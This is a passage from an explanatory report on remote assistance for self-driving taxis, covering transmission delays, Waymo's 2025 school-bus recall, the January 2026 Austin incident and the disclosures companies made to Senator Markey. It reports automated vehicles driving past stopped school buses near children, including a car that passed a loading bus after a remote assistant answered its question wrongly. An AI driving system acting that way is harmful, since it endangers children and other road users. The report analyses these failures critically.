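| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms (median) | 5.0 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 4.0 m |
| Motional, car to worker | 300 ms | 6.0 m |
| Motional, worker to car | 80 ms | 1.6 m |
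| May Mobility, usual | 100 to 140 ms | 2.0 to 2.8 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 10.1 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 6.7 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | |

The distances assume that the cars are driven remotely at 45 mph, which none of these companies says it does. Tesla comes closest. As a last resort, its workers may take direct control of a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. With a delay of 300 milliseconds each way, a car at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres during each delay, which is too far when a child is nearby, though tolerable beside a kerb. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stranded car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

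In its original letter to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said that a delay of 300 milliseconds can reduce driving performance, citing a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues. The senator's March report cites the same paper for the stronger claim that such a delay can make remote driving "dangerous". The report acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay has to be to make remote assistance dangerous.

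The delay matters much less when the car is stopped and waiting for an answer. A pedestrian walks about 35 centimetres in 250 milliseconds, and the car can check its surroundings again before it moves. The senator's office is right that Waymo's Philippine centres have a slower connection, but the extra tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds a worker needs to look and decide. Long interruptions would matter more, and Waymo's medians don't measure how often those occur.

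### The school-bus recall

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on 22 September. The car came out of a side street and stopped beside a bus with flashing red lights. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm.

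NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, gives the company's explanation for such cases. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. A car waiting for a stopped bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

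So these cars recognised the bus and yielded to it, but then made an error in prediction and planning. Waymo doesn't mention any call to a remote assistant in its explanation, so the cars may have failed without requesting help.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, when all of them already had the new software. The company knew of 12 traffic citations for improperly passing school buses. The Austin school district in Texas had counted 19 violations by then, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, as CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports.

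### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, during hours the school district had asked Waymo to avoid. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. The bus was in the right-hand westbound lane, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

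An empty Waymo car heading east in the left through-lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the other westbound lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right. Then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".

The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

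The NTSB says its preliminary report is subject to change and the board is still determining the probable cause. News reports have filled some gaps in the board's account. For example, Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing vehicles "prompted" the car to ask its question, but the NTSB gives no reason for the question. In January the board expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027.

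### Why the assistant may have said no

The NTSB has documented the question, the answer, the state of the bus and the movements of the other vehicles. It hasn't published what the assistant saw, how long the answer took or why it was wrong. Any explanation of the error is therefore an inference, though some fit the facts better than others.

Senator Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence was to blame. Neither seems likely. The Waymo car had already stopped for the bus, so the signals had probably been on for some seconds. A delay of 150 milliseconds couldn't have hidden them, though a frozen picture might have. The assistants with only foreign licences work in the Philippines, not Michigan. The car's question was also about what was in the picture, and recognising a stop arm doesn't require knowledge of Texas law.

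A poor view is a more plausible explanation. The three vehicles that passed in the other westbound lane drove between the Waymo car and the bus, and could have briefly blocked the car's cameras. A stop arm also swings out at right angles to the bus, so from directly alongside it looks like a thin edge. The assistant may also have had little context, because an assistant joins partway through, whereas a driver approaching the bus would have seen it slow down and extend its stop arms.

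The wording of the question probably made a mistake more likely. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could mean that the signals were off, that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or that the assistant was looking at the wrong vehicle. It also didn't mention that "No" would send the car past the bus. An assistant with any doubt should have answered "Yes", because a wrong "Yes" would have caused only a short wait, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child. It isn't known whether the screen had an option for "I can't tell".

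Time pressure may have played a part. Waymo measures its assistants on handling time, which encourages them to answer quickly, but it also measures correctness and suspends their certification at once for mistakes, which encourages care. There is no evidence of which incentive mattered here.

Four other vehicles passed the bus before the assistant answered, and they may have misled the assistant. Someone watching them on a screen might reasonably have concluded that the signals were off. But those drivers, presumably human, had a full view of the bus and passed it anyway. A better picture might not have been enough, then, although some of the drivers may have seen the signals and ignored them.

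Waymo says its cars refuse suggested paths that are unsafe in current conditions, but that check didn't help on East Oltorf Street. It works well when there is a cyclist in the path, because the car can detect the cyclist. On East Oltorf Street the lane ahead was presumably clear, and the only reason to stay put was the signal that the car had just asked about. Once the assistant had answered, the software may have had no remaining reason to reject the advice.

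One remedy would be to ask a second worker before passing anything that might be a school bus, but two people watching video with the same blocked view could easily make the same mistake. A simpler rule would keep the car waiting, whatever the worker answers, as long as its software still assigns a fair probability to a stop arm being present.

### Experiments with remote operators

Laboratory results are more reassuring than the Austin event. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) tested a prototype workstation with 34 people who were professionally qualified as a "technical supervisor", the role German law requires for Level 4 cars. The participants handled typical requests in a simulator, even while doing a second task. They understood the situations well enough and resolved them quickly.

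The experiment shows that the job is feasible, but it was too small to measure rare mistakes. Suppose assistants give a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests. If 34 people handled ten requests each, there would be a 71 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answers. At the same error rate, a fleet with 10,000 requests a day would get ten dangerous answers a day on average.

The number of simultaneous requests also matters. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, had 23 people guide cars past road works with up to four requests at a time. They compared three methods, called path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance. These methods leave different amounts of the work to the car, and a worker who has to specify every bend has less time for the next request.

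Requests can also come in waves, because one event can confuse many cars. If a tenth of Waymo's 3,000 cars asked for help at once, about 70 assistants would face 300 requests. If each request took 30 seconds, the last cars would wait about two minutes for an assistant. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* (2026) mentions that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at junctions during a blackout in San Francisco, but not whether they were waiting for answers.

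Companies could hire more assistants, but then many would sit idle on an ordinary day. One expert in the study of teleoperation screens said remote operation pays only if workers fill their waiting time with other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. That would bring back the divided attention that made people in the complacency experiments miss failures.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The agency will examine whether the 2025 software update was adequate and what caused the later violations. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

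Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations supports the claim of improvement, because the 12 citations in the recall report came within about seven weeks of autumn 2025 and, by Waymo's account, it received none in the same weeks of 2026. But the months since March include the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses.

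Waymo had also claimed in December 2025 that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly calculated that they were perhaps ten times worse up to January. Settling this would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered. Waymo has said only that its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week.

The January event also suggests that the recall fix addressed a different fault from those behind the remaining violations. The fix stopped cars from moving off to make way for a bus. In Austin the car stopped and sent a question to a remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer, so the car would have passed the bus even if the update had worked as Waymo intended.

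### What the companies disclosed and withheld

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with assistants abroad. About half of them work in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only Waymo's staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. Tesla's assistants work in Austin and Palo Alto, Motional's in Las Vegas, May Mobility's in Ann Arbor, and Aurora's in Pittsburgh and Coppell, Texas. Zoox and Nuro say only that theirs are in the United States.

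Shifts and breaks differ widely between companies. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts. Tesla's work about seven and a half hours, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. This seems the most sensible schedule given the vigilance research, although answering occasional questions is less monotonous than watching a road.

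Waymo refused to tell the senator how often assistants step in, arguing that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software's performance because the cars resolve most of them unaided. That is a fair objection to giving the raw number, but the senator also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan. That figure would have addressed the objection, and Waymo withheld it too.

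Waymo's staffing figures give only a rough limit on the number of requests per trip. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, during which the cars complete about 400,000 trips. If each request took a minute and the assistants worked without a break, they could answer at most 1.8 requests per trip. In 2021 an anonymous former Waymo operator told Reuters that he intervened about 30 times a day. At that rate, with eight-hour shifts, today's staff would answer about one request for every nine trips. The software has changed a great deal since 2021, so the true figure could well lie outside this range.

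The companies have withheld from the public how much they rely on remote assistants and how often the assistants' answers are wrong. But Waymo published an account of the role in 2024, as its *Advice, not control* (2026) notes, so School Bus Fleet's headline goes too far in accusing the companies of hiding their reliance on remote operators. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has asked NHTSA to investigate and announced legislation on assistants' location and qualifications, transmission delay and reporting.

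Reporting would probably do the most good of those proposals. The senator had asked each company to describe any crash, disengagement or near miss that remote assistance contributed to. Motional said it had none. Waymo sent its reply on 17 February, five weeks after the assistant in Novi answered "No", and treated this part of it as confidential. Waymo might not have counted the Austin event as a near miss, since no child was hit. The NTSB published the assistant's answer two weeks after Waymo's letter.
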